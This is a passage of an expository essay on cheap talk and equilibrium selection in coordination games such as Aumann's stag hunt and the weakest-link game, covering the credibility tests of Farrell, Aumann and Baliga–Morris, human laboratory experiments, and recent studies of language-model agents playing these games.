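# Cheap talk and efficient equilibria among language-model agents

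## Several stable outcomes, one of them better for everyone

In game theory, a coordination problem is a situation in which several parties choose separately and each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Many such problems have more than one stable outcome. Sometimes everyone agrees on which outcome is best but they still end up in a worse one, because the action that leads to the best outcome turns out badly for anyone who takes it when the others don't. Economists have long argued about whether free, non-binding conversation beforehand helps people reach the better outcome. The same question now arises for AI agents built on large language models, which can plan, bargain and send one another messages before they act.

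A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing their own action alone. *Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) relates this idea to advice. If a theory recommends an action to every player, and the players know the theory, they will all follow it only if nobody wants to depart from it while expecting the others to follow it. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, because it only has to be stable against one player changing their action at a time.

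Some games have several equilibria that all players rank in the same order. Economists call these Pareto-ranked equilibria, and the one every player prefers is the efficient, or payoff-dominant, equilibrium.

### Aumann's stag hunt

The standard example goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone, which is a smaller but certain meal. The game theorist Robert Aumann assigned payoffs to a two-player variant in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reprints them. The first number in each cell is the first hunter's payoff.

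| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **First hunter: hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches alone lowers their own payoff from 9 to 8. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches alone lowers it from 7 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one where they hunt stag.

In the stag hunt, a player gets the highest payoff by cooperating with another cooperator, so the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the partner. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, the highest payoff comes from defecting against a cooperator, and mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), an experiment on language models, distinguishes the two games by this difference in the rank order of payoffs.

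Suppose a hunter believes the partner will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag then yields 9*p* on average, and hunting hare yields 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Stag is the better choice only when 9*p* is larger than 7 + *p*, which requires *p* to be larger than 7/8. A hunter who is 85 percent sure the partner will hunt stag should therefore still hunt hare.

The threshold is high because one mistake is much worse than the other. A hunter who hunts hare when the partner hunts stag loses 1 (8 instead of 9), while one who hunts stag when the partner hunts hare loses 7 (0 instead of 7). Hunting stag is therefore worth it only if the odds that the partner will do the same are better than seven to one. At exactly those odds, a probability of 7/8, a hunter is indifferent, and there is a third equilibrium in which both hunters choose at random, picking stag with that probability. If a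 hunter's confidence that the partner will hunt stag rises slightly above 7/8, stag becomes the better choice, and if it falls slightly below, hare does.

In Aumann's table, a hare hunter earns 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 otherwise, so each hunter wants the partner to hunt stag whatever they themselves plan to do. Many stag hunts lack this feature. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes the hare hunter's payoff as independent of the other player, and *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) defines the safe action as one that yields a fixed amount no matter what anyone else does. Aumann's argument about what a message can prove depends on the hare hunter earning more when the partner hunts stag.

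### The weakest-link game

Joint work often comes in degrees, and it may be only as good as its worst part. The weakest-link game, which van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied with human players, captures this. Each player picks a costly effort level and the reward depends on the lowest level anyone picks. In the version that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, gave to groups of five language models, efforts run from 0 to 5 in whole steps and each player receives

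payoff = 3 × (lowest effort in the group) − 2 × (own effort).

Suppose everyone picks the same level *k*. A player who goes one step higher loses 2, because the extra effort doesn't raise the minimum. A player who goes one step lower saves 2 but loses 3, because the minimum falls too. Neither change benefits the player, so every common effort level is an equilibrium, and it gives each player 3*k* − 2*k* = *k*. Each player earns 5 when everyone picks 5, and nothing when everyone picks 0. The game has six such equilibria, and all the players rank them in the same order.

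A player's payoff depends only on their own effort and the lowest effort among the others, so the whole game fits in one table.

| Own effort | Others' lowest: 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | −4 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **3** | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **4** | −8 | −5 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **5** | −10 | −7 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

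The largest number in every column is on the diagonal, so a player's best reply is always to match the lowest effort among the others. The bottom row shows that a player who gives 5 loses 10 if even one other player gives 0. Each extra step of effort lowers a player's payoff by 2 for certain and adds 3 only if everyone else goes at least that high, so the step is worth taking only when the probability of that exceeds 2/3. This condition is harder to meet in a larger group, because more players must all go that high.

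### Why reasoning alone does not choose

Even clever players may not play all-5, although they can work out that it is best for everyone and that the others can see this too. Each player's best action depends on what the others will do, which this calculation doesn't tell them. The others have the same problem, because the minimum they are trying to match depends partly on this player. If everyone expects the lowest effort to be 2, everyone does best to choose 2, and the expectation comes true. Nobody has made a mistake, and nothing that happens in play gives anyone a reason to expect something else next time.

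Game theorists have tried to narrow down equilibria by adding requirements to the definition, for instance by ruling out equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. Such requirements do not rule out either equilibrium of the stag hunt, both-stag or both-hare. Van Damme and Carlsson point out that an equilibrium meets all such requirements when a player who deviates alone is strictly worse off, which is true of both.

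The economist Thomas Schelling thought about this problem in connection with war. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) illustrates it with a game in which two countries at peace get 4 each, two countries at war get 2 each, and a country that attacks a peaceful neighbor gets 3 and leaves the neighbor with 0. Peace is the better choice for a country only if it believes the other will keep the peace with probability above 2/3. Schelling thought peace was the most plausible outcome when players are rational, carry out their plans perfectly and know each other's payoffs, though not all game theorists agree. He also thought a little nervousness could destroy it. His example was a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the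 other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out to build a theory that selects a single equilibrium in every game. They used two criteria, which select different equilibria in the stag hunt.

The first is payoff dominance: choose the equilibrium that every player likes best. In Aumann's table that is both-stag.

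Risk dominance instead compares equilibria by how much trust they require. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, stag pays 4.5 on average and hare pays 7.5, so both-hare is risk-dominant. Equivalently, the threshold probability of stag at which a player becomes indifferent, 7/8, is above one half. For two-player games in which the players' payoffs differ, van Damme gives the general rule that both-stag is risk-dominant if the two players' thresholds add up to less than 1. In Aumann's game they add up to 14/8. If two players in the weakest-link game may choose only 0 or 5, both choosing 0 is risk-dominant, because an effort of 5 earns −2.5 on average against a partner equally likely to choose either, while 0 earns 0.

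A small change to Aumann's table shows how payoff dominance and risk dominance differ. If each hunter gets 3 extra whenever the partner hunts hare, each gets 10 when both hunt hare, and a lone stag hunter gets 3. Hunters receive the bonus whichever action they take, so their incentives are unchanged. The threshold for hunting stag is still 7/8, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is the same. But the efficient equilibrium switches from both-stag to both-hare. Payoff dominance therefore depends on something no hunter has reason to consider when choosing. One of Harsanyi and Selten's axioms for risk dominance rules this out by requiring the same answer for any two games in which the players' best replies are the same. Their theory as a whole doesn't meet that requirement, as van Damme notes, because it also compares the payoffs of equilibria.

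That is a serious objection to payoff dominance. Its defenders reply that the players know they would agree on the better equilibrium if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson answer that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group, when the theory needs to explain how separate individuals reach that equilibrium. They also describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is the efficient equilibrium. But for someone who cares only about average winnings, accepting makes sense only if they are more than 90 percent confident that the other person will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person.

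Earlier work by Carlsson and van Damme also gives a positive argument for risk dominance. They supposed that players are slightly uncertain about the payoffs and that each gets their own imprecise reading of them. For some extreme readings, one action is best no matter what the partner does. A player whose reading is close to those must expect the partner to take that action with a fair probability, which rules out the alternative for this player too. The same reasoning then applies to players with less extreme readings, and in two-player games with two actions it leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium. With more than two players, this method and the various extensions of risk dominance generally give different answers, so the support for any one of them is weaker.

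Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but by 1995, Charness reports, further thought about Aumann's argument had persuaded Harsanyi to rely on risk dominance alone. People's behavior does not confirm either position. In an experiment reported in *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) found that payoff dominance and risk dominance each have a separate, significant effect on what people choose, but acknowledges that even simple cases of real coordination remain hard to predict.

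Here, "efficient" refers only to outcomes for the players. For example, sellers who compete repeatedly can be in an equilibrium where they all charge the monopoly price, which is very profitable for them but harms their buyers.

### What talk could add

Cheap talk is communication that binds no one and doesn't change the payoffs. If two hunters exchange promises, the equilibria in Aumann's table stay the same, and only the hunters' expectations of each other can change. If a message raises a hunter's estimate of the probability that the other will hunt stag from below 7/8 to above it, stag becomes that hunter's best action. If both estimates rise above 7/8, the better outcome sustains itself without enforcement.

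The theory doesn't guarantee this. Every game with cheap talk has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and everyone ignores them. A speaker who is ignored has no reason to prefer one message to another and may as well talk at random, which makes listeners right to ignore the messages. So both-hare remains a possible result however good the channel is, and whether talk helps depends on whether the parties find the messages believable.

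This matters in practice for language-model agents because developers increasingly deploy them in groups where, as Shi and colleagues describe, they state their intentions before acting, and their shared work can have the payoffs of a stag hunt. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose between a risky action, QUERY, and a safe one, LOCAL. If both query, they get 0.55 each, and if both stay local, they get 0.35 each. An agent that queries alone gets −0.10, while its partner gets 0.50. By the same arithmetic used for Aumann's table, an agent should query only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the other will. Sending the message "I am going to query" takes almost no effort and might provide that confidence.

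Cheap talk can lead agents to the better outcome only while the game remains a stag hunt. In the example, querying reduces an agent's payoff by 0.10. If it reduced the payoff by 0.20, both agents would still prefer both querying, which gives each 0.45, to both staying local, which gives each 0.35. But an agent whose partner queries would now get 0.50 by staying local. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and an agent that cares only about its own payoff would do better to stay local even if it believed all its partner's messages.

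## When an announced intention is believable

Suppose one of Aumann's hunters says "I will hunt stag." A sensible listener will ask why the speaker wants to be believed. Farrell and Rabin (1996) turn this question into two tests in *Cheap Talk*.

They illustrate the tests with two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who leave work in separate cars and want to eat dinner together. The town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Each colleague gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the station. If they miss each other, each gets 0, except that anyone eating alone at the station gets −2. Susan says she is going to the second restaurant.

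A message is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry out the announced action when the listener believes the announcement. Susan's message is self-committing because, if she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects to find him at the restaurant she named and wants to go there. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. Susan's message is also self-signaling, because if she planned to go elsewhere and Roberto believed her, he would drive to the wrong restaurant and she would eat alone. Roberto therefore has no reason to doubt her, and she can secure a payoff of 3 for each of them by naming any of the good restaurants.

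The dispute is about messages that are self-committing but not self-signaling. Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that a listener should believe any self-committing announcement. Aumann argued in 1990 that the announcement must also be self-signaling. His stag hunt is the standard example of a game where the two positions lead to different predictions.

### The tests as payoff inequalities

In a symmetric stag hunt, let R be what each player gets when both hunt stag, and P what each gets when both hunt hare. When they choose differently, the hare hunter gets T and the stag hunter gets S. In Aumann's table R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. A listener who believes an announcement does best to copy it, so the tests for the message "stag" become:

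- **Self-committing:** R > T. A speaker who expects the listener to hunt stag prefers to hunt stag too.
- **Self-signaling:** R > S and P > T. A speaker who plans to hunt stag wants the listener to hunt stag, and a speaker who plans to hunt hare wants the listener to hunt hare.

Aumann's payoffs satisfy R > T (9 against 8) and R > S (9 against 0). They violate P > T (7 against 8).

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, state the tests for games with any number of actions. An action is self-committing if it is the speaker's best choice when the listener makes the best reply to it. They call a whole game self-signaling if the speaker always wants the listener to make the best reply to the action the speaker is going to take. This requirement is strong because it covers every announcement the speaker could make. In a two-action stag hunt, it reduces to the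 same pair of inequalities.

Every stag hunt passes the first test, since R > T is part of what makes both-stag an equilibrium. The second test depends on whether a hare hunter wants the partner to hunt stag, which has no bearing on how anyone should play. Suppose each hunter in Aumann's game gets an extra 1.5 whenever the partner hunts hare. Like the bonus of 3 considered earlier, this leaves the 7/8 threshold unchanged, but it is small enough that both-stag, at 9 each, is still the efficient equilibrium. A hare hunter now gets 8.5 if the partner hunts hare and 8 if the partner hunts stag, so nobody who plans to hunt hare wants to be taken for a stag hunter. The message "stag" is now self-signaling, even though the problem of choosing an action is the same.

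That probability threshold also has a general form. Stag is the better choice when the probability that the partner hunts stag exceeds

(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

Here P − S is the payoff lost by hunting stag when the other player hunts hare, and R − T is the payoff lost by hunting hare when the other player hunts stag. In Aumann's game these are 7 and 1. The threshold is how confident the listener must be that the speaker will hunt stag, and T − P is how much a hare hunter gains by creating that confidence falsely.

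### Why the word "stag" might prove nothing

Aumann argued that a speaker will say "stag" whatever they plan to do. A speaker who plans to hunt hare gets 8 if the listener hunts stag and 7 if the listener hunts hare. A speaker who plans to hunt stag gets 9 if the listener also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Both speakers therefore want the listener to hunt stag, and both say "stag" to encourage it. The listener learns only that the speaker wants a stag-hunting partner, which was already clear from the payoffs. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) summarizes the listener's reasoning as "He would say that anyway." Aumann concluded, in a passage that Charness quotes, that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

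One might object that a speaker who can bring about both-stag has no reason to plan on hare. But a speaker who doubts the power of the announcement does have a reason. Let *q* be the probability, in the speaker's mind, that the word "stag" will get the listener to hunt stag, and suppose the listener otherwise hunts hare. The speaker's sensible plans then have these average payoffs:

| Plan | Average payoff |
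|---|---|
| Say "stag" and hunt stag | 9*q* |
| Say "stag" and hunt hare | 7 + *q* |
| Say "hare" and hunt hare | 7 |

If the speaker thinks the listener is as likely as not to respond, the three plans have expected payoffs of 4.5, 7.5 and 7, so the best plan is to say "stag" and hunt hare. This plan is best for every *q* between 0 and 7/8. The speaker does better by keeping the promise and hunting stag only when *q* is above 7/8. Saying "hare" is never the best plan if there is any chance that saying "stag" will work.

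*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) shows that the argument holds even when the players share a language. Lo assumes that a listener may ignore what the speaker says or take it literally, but never takes it to mean the opposite. Lo then removes every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and repeats the process with the strategies that remain. In the investment game Lo uses as a test case, both players get 2 if both invest and 0 if neither does, while a lone investor loses 1 and the other player gains 1. The first round removes saying "not", because every speaker prefers the listener to invest. The only message left is "invest", which speakers may send whether or not they will invest. The process stops there, and every outcome of the original game is still possible.

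Lo applies the same procedure to a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a club. Here, a speaker who is going to the club wants the partner to believe it. The procedure therefore eliminates the strategy of announcing "opera" and then going to the club, so the partner can take the announcement literally, and the couple end up at the speaker's favorite place. Lo proves that in any game that passes both tests, the speaker gets the equilibrium they like best.

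### Deciding before or after speaking

Farrell accepted that Aumann's criticism is compelling if the speaker chooses an action before choosing a message. He wrote, in a sentence that Charness also quotes, that "matters are rather unclear" when the speaker sends the message first and then decides how to act.

The order matters because an undecided speaker can be influenced by their own announcement. After saying "stag", the speaker considers how the listener probably took it. If the speaker is more than 7/8 sure that the listener will now hunt stag, hunting stag is the speaker's best choice and the announcement comes true. The listener can reason the same way and conclude that the speaker will keep the promise. But this works only if the speaker expects to be believed and the listener is more than 7/8 sure that the speaker does. A speaker who expects disbelief will hunt hare, and a listener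 who foresees this will be right to disbelieve. Charness observes that believing the announcement and disbelieving it are both internally consistent.

Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, formalize Farrell's point. In their model, the speaker first tells the listener whether the message will name an action or stay vague. The speaker then sends the message and acts out of the listener's sight, and the listener acts last. Naming an action counts as credible if each message the speaker could send would be true in an equilibrium where the listener believed it. In Aumann's game, a speaker who announces "stag" or "hare" and is believed will hunt the animal they named, because the listener will hunt it too. Both announcements would be true, so the listener believes either one. The speaker therefore says "stag", and the only outcome the model allows is that both hunt stag.

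The result changes if the speaker acts first and talks afterwards. A speaker who has already hunted hare gains 1 by claiming to have hunted stag. Naming an action is therefore no longer credible, the speaker can only be vague, and all three equilibria of the original game remain possible. Ordinary game theory cannot explain why the order should matter, because it treats a speaker's message and action as parts of one plan. Zultan addresses this in *Timing of Messages and the Aumann Conjecture* by modeling the speaker as several selves.

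In Schlag and Vida's model, the listener believes every message that could be true, and both players know this. That is a large assumption, since Aumann's argument is about whether to believe the speaker. Lo's players also share a language, but the listener can ignore it, so the players are no longer guaranteed to both choose stag. The theoretical disagreement is therefore largely about whether to assume that the listener trusts the speaker or to require that the payoffs justify that trust.

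Even when a message means something, the result can be inefficient. Schlag and Vida describe an equilibrium of Aumann's game with two possible messages. Both players hunt hare after the first message, and each independently hunts stag with probability 7/8 after the second. The second message gives each player an average payoff of 7.875, compared with 7 when both hunt hare, so the speaker always sends it. Although the listener responds to it correctly, both players hunt stag with a probability of only 49/64.

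### Why Farrell and Rabin expect talk to help

Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that cheap talk "will do a good deal" to get the hunters to hunt the stag. They base this on their view of how people use language rather than on the two tests. They argue that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This makes the babbling equilibrium implausible when nobody has a reason to lie, because the players would have to treat plain English as noise.

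Understanding the message is not enough to settle the stag hunt, because the listener still has a reason to distrust it. Overcoming that distrust requires a further assumption about behavior. Farrell and Rabin offer one when they remark in passing that people lie less, and question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should.

Suppose some speakers always do what they say, while the others say "stag" and hunt hare. In Aumann's game, a listener should hunt stag only if more than 7/8 of speakers are honest. But if listeners are that confident, the dishonest speakers can expect them to hunt stag. Those speakers then get 9 by keeping their word and 8 by breaking it, so self-interest can sustain trust once honesty is common enough to establish it.

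Farrell and Rabin cite business collusion as a case where talk seems to work without being self-signaling. Suppose two firms have been competing by selling large quantities, and one proposes that both cut output to keep prices high and return to competition if either cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, keeping the agreement is an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. It is not self-signaling, because a firm that means to cheat also wants its rival to cut output, if only for one period. On Aumann's reasoning, such a proposal should be ineffective and therefore harmless. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin say the experimental evidence generally supports the law. Laboratory tests of the stag hunt itself have produced mixed results.

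### When players do not know each other's costs

Aumann's argument is hard to judge partly because its insincere speaker is hypothetical. The players know all the payoffs, and nothing in them forces anyone to hunt hare. Baliga and Morris make insincerity a real possibility in the game by giving the speaker a private reason not to cooperate. They can then work out which messages are informative in equilibrium without assuming anything about trust.

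Two firms each decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90, and each firm earns 100 if both invest. A firm also receives a spillover, *x*, whenever the other firm invests. The spillover is positive if one firm's investment raises demand for the other's products, and negative if, for example, one firm's new software creates costs for a business partner.

| | Second firm invests | Second firm does not |
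|---|---|---|
| **First firm invests** | 10 + *x*, 10 + *x* | −90, *x* |
| **First firm does not** | *x*, −90 | 0, 0 |

A firm gets *x* whatever it does itself, so *x* doesn't affect its best action. It should invest if the probability that the other firm will invest is above 9/10.

Now suppose the first firm's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only that firm knows which. At a cost of 110, it loses money by investing even if the other firm invests. The second firm can therefore be at most 80 percent confident that the first will invest, so its expected gain from investing rather than staying out is at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10. Without communication, neither firm invests, even when both have low costs and would gain from investing together.

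If *x* is −1, talk solves the problem because the first firm reports its cost truthfully and both firms invest if that cost is low. A high-cost firm has no reason to lie, since it would lose 1 if the second firm invested. If *x* is +1, a high-cost firm would gain 1 by claiming a low cost, so the claim conveys no information and neither firm invests in any equilibrium. Raising *x* from −1 to +1 therefore rules out joint investment, even though it increases what each firm would earn from it from 9 to 11.

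Baliga and Morris prove a general form of this result for one-way communication in which only the speaker has private information. If the listener has two actions and every kind of speaker wants the listener to take the same one, whatever the speaker does next, no equilibrium contains an informative message. Every speaker would send whichever message made that action more likely, so no one would send a less effective one.

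For truthful talk to succeed, the speaker must also prefer the equilibrium that the truth leads to over the one that a lie would produce. With *x* at −11, a low-cost speaker gets −1 if both firms invest and 0 if neither does. The speaker would therefore rather pretend to have high costs so that neither firm invests, even though the game is self-signaling.

The impossibility result can fail when both firms speak. In another of Baliga and Morris's examples, the spillover is +1 and each firm's cost is 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Low-cost and high-cost firms send one message, and medium-cost firms send another. Low-cost firms invest if the two messages match, medium-cost firms invest only if both firms sent the medium-cost message, and high-cost firms never invest.

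A high-cost firm wants to send whichever message makes its partner most likely to invest. Its usual message leads the partner to invest with probability 1/2, and the medium-cost message with probability 1/3, so it has no reason to switch. A medium-cost firm prefers a 1/3 chance of a partner it can be certain will invest, which is worth 11/3 on average, to collecting the spillover half the time. Without messages it could never invest, because it needs to be 90 percent sure that its partner will, and at least 1/6 of potential partners won't. Talk is informative here, even though every firm always wants the other to invest, because the effect of one firm's message depends on what the other firm says.

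### The games that language models play

Researchers have had language models play several games of this kind, and the two tests give different results for these games. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* uses a two-player stag hunt in which a player gets 5 if both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare against a stag hunter, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Its prisoner's dilemma uses the same four numbers, but a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a four-player stag hunt. Each player gets 10 if all four hunt stag, a hare hunter always gets 3, and anyone who hunts stag while another player hunts hare gets 0.

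The table compares these games with Aumann's, the choice between QUERY and LOCAL, and the five-player weakest-link game, in which the message is a promise to give an effort of 5.

| Game | Self-committing? | Self-signaling? | What a player who takes the safe action gains if the others take the risky one | Confidence needed to take the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's stag hunt | Yes (9 > 8) | No | 1 | 7/8 |
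| QUERY or LOCAL | Yes (0.55 > 0.50) | No | 0.15 | 9/10 |
| Two-player stag hunt (5, 3, 1, 0) | Yes (5 > 3) | No | 2 | 1/3 |
| Four-player stag hunt | Yes (10 > 3) | Borderline | 0 | 3/10 that all three others hunt stag |
| Weakest-link game | Yes (5 > 4) | Borderline | 0 | 2/3 that all four others give 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No (3 < 5) | No | 4 | No confidence is enough |

In the two-player stag hunt, an agent that plans to hunt hare has a motive to say "stag", since a stag-hunting partner raises its payoff from 1 to 3. By Aumann's reasoning, the message therefore doesn't show that the agent will hunt stag. But the listener should hunt stag even if it ignores the message and has no idea what its partner will do. Against a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, stag pays 2.5 on average and hare pays 2, so the efficient equilibrium is also the risk-dominant one.

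The four-player game has the opposite combination. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by misleading them. Clark and colleagues point out that Aumann's argument does not apply to games with such a safe action. The hare hunter gains nothing by telling the truth either, so the table calls the case borderline. The game is hard because each player needs all three others to cooperate. If an agent thinks the other three will each hunt stag with the same independent probability, that probability must be above about 67 percent for stag to pay more on average than hare. Three partners who each choose at random would all hunt stag only one time in eight, so hunting stag would pay 1.25 on average. One believable announcement is therefore not enough, because a listener also needs confidence in the other two players.

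The weakest-link game is similar. A player who plans an effort of 2 gets 2 whether the others give 2 or 5, so it gains nothing by getting them to give more than it does. But if there are four others and they choose independently, each must give 5 with a probability of about 90 percent for there to be a 2/3 chance that all of them do. A promise to cooperate fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is never the better choice, however confident a player is that the other will cooperate.

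These comparisons apply to a single round. The two stag-hunt experiments repeat the game, which can give an agent a reason to keep its word now so that others will believe it later. In both, agents also send their messages before choosing their actions, as Farrell's reply requires. But a model that has already worked out its action when it writes the message is in the position Aumann described, even if it formally chooses later.

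Experiments called "stag hunts" can thus pose quite different problems. In the two-player game, the risk built into the payoffs doesn't explain why agents fail to hunt stag without messages, and success with messages doesn't show that talk can overcome a high threshold. Success in the four-player game does show agents overcoming substantial doubt about one another, but nobody in that game profits from a false promise. Of the language-model games in the table, only the choice between QUERY and LOCAL is a stag hunt with both a high threshold and a motive to mislead, so it is the closest to the situation in which Aumann thought talk would fail.

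## How people respond to announced intentions

Aumann and Farrell disagree about how a listener should treat an announcement that an insincere speaker would also make. Economists have tested how people actually treat such announcements, mostly in experiments where students play for small sums of money. The actions have neutral labels such as A and B, so participants get no hint from the instructions that one is braver or more cooperative.

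### Speaking before acting, and after

Charness tested Aumann's argument on 252 people at a university in Barcelona. They played ten periods, each time with an anonymous partner drawn at random from a group of six. In most sessions, one randomly chosen player in each pair completed the sentence "I intend to play ..." on a slip of paper. The partner read the slip, and both then chose their actions.

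The three stag hunts in the experiment differ only in what a lone stag hunter earns. The last is Aumann's game with the payoffs multiplied by ten. Payoffs are in pesetas, at about 150 to the dollar.

| Both stag | Hare against stag | Both hare | Stag against hare | Confidence needed to hunt stag | Pairs that both hunt stag, no messages | Pairs that both hunt stag, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
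| 90 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 2/3 | 21% | 84% |
| 90 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 6/7 | 13% | 88% |
| 90 | 80 | 70 | 0 | 7/8 | 17% | 86% |

The messages changed behavior a great deal, and about as much in the riskiest game as in the safest. By Aumann's argument they should have changed nothing, because in all three games a hare hunter gains 10 if the partner hunts stag. Speakers announced stag 95 percent of the time. After such an announcement, the speaker and the listener each hunted stag in 94 percent of cases, and both did in 90 percent.

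As Aumann predicted, speakers who hunted hare often announced stag, doing so on 19 of 30 occasions. But this was rare enough that listeners could earn more by trusting announcements of stag. In Aumann's own game, trusting them is worthwhile if speakers keep more than 87.5 percent of their promises to hunt stag, and they kept 79 of 89, or 89 percent. Given how these speakers behaved, a listener who believed them and hunted stag earned about 80 pesetas on average, compared with about 79 for hunting hare.

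Charness tested whether the speakers had felt bound by what they had written. He had another group play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 90 each, mutual defection pays 70 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 120 and leaves the cooperator with 10. Speakers promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time, but they kept only 7 of 71 promises, and listeners rarely believed them. Unlike the promises in the stag hunt, these were not self-committing, and putting them in writing did not produce cooperation when speakers could earn more by breaking them.

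Another 36 people played the second stag hunt, but this time the speaker marked a choice on a decision sheet before sending a message about it, and the listener knew this. Speakers still claimed to have chosen stag 82 percent of the time, but only 57 percent of those claims were true. Both players hunted stag in 38 percent of pairings, compared with 88 percent when the message came first.

This supports Farrell's view that the order matters, although the payoffs are the same in both cases. The speakers themselves hunted stag 93 percent of the time when they spoke first and 47 percent when they had to act first.

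The average of 38 percent hides large differences between groups. Of the six groups that played in the reversed order, two hunted stag almost all the time, two soon settled on hare, and two were still divided after ten periods. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998), an earlier draft, suggests that reversing the order lowers listeners' trust to near the critical level, so that some groups end up above it and others below. The spread also fits Schlag and Vida's model, in which all the equilibria of the original game remain possible if the speaker acts first.

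It is unclear whether a message sent after the action helps at all, because there were so few groups. When Charness counted each group as one observation, sending the message after the action was significantly worse than sending it before, but not significantly better than sending no message. The improvement over no message is significant if every choice is counted separately, but this overstates the evidence because people in the same group influence one another.

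### When a hare hunter gains by being trusted

Clark and colleagues kept the message rule fixed and changed the payoffs. Their main experiment had 160 participants at the University of Manchester, in eight sessions of 20. Each person played ten rounds and never met the same partner twice. In half the sessions, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose ..." on a computer at the same time, then saw each other's messages before acting.

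| | Both stag | Hare against stag | Both hare | Stag against hare | Confidence needed to hunt stag | Pairs that both hunt stag, no messages | Pairs that both hunt stag, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game I** | 1000 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 4/5 | 2% | 70% |
| **Game II** | 1000 | 900 | 700 | 0 | 7/8 | 5.5% | 18.5% |

A player who hunts hare in Game I gets 800 whatever the partner does, and so gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag. In Game II, a hare hunter gets 200 more if the partner hunts stag, and so can gain from a false promise. Without messages, people played the two games in much the same way. With messages, they announced stag more than 80 percent of the time in both games. When both players announced stag, both went on to hunt it in 137 of 148 cases in Game I, but in only 32 of 130 in Game II. A player in Game II who saw that both had announced stag could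 expect the partner to hunt it about half the time, so hunting hare was more profitable.

Aumann's argument predicts this pattern, but the two games differ in the confidence they require as well as in the motive to mislead. Game II's higher threshold is probably not the main cause, because raising the threshold from 2/3 to 7/8 in Barcelona, with the same motive to mislead, had no visible effect on how well messages worked.

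Clark and colleagues then tried a third game, in which players benefit from telling the truth. Both players get 1000 if they hunt stag and 900 if they hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 700 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hare hunter now wants the partner to hunt hare too, so "stag" is self-signaling, and the confidence needed to hunt stag falls to 3/4. People kept 18 of 25 agreements to hunt stag and 21 of 22 agreements to hunt hare. But only about half of the announcements were for stag, and players mostly settled on hare.

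The participants had a good reason to announce hare. Hunting hare together paid 900, and when the two announcements differed, most players went for hare. The frequencies Clark and colleagues report imply that a player who announced hare and then responded as well as possible would earn about 880 on average, compared with 856 for one who announced stag. They calculate that announcing stag would have been better if hunting hare together had paid less than about 850. Players can therefore fail to reach the efficient equilibrium even when messages are fully believable, because they may not think that equilibrium is worth proposing.

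### Why Barcelona and Manchester differ

The payoffs alone cannot explain why messages worked in one city and mostly failed in the other. Charness had 24 people in Barcelona play Game II with only one player in each pair speaking, and both players hunted stag in 84 percent of pairings.

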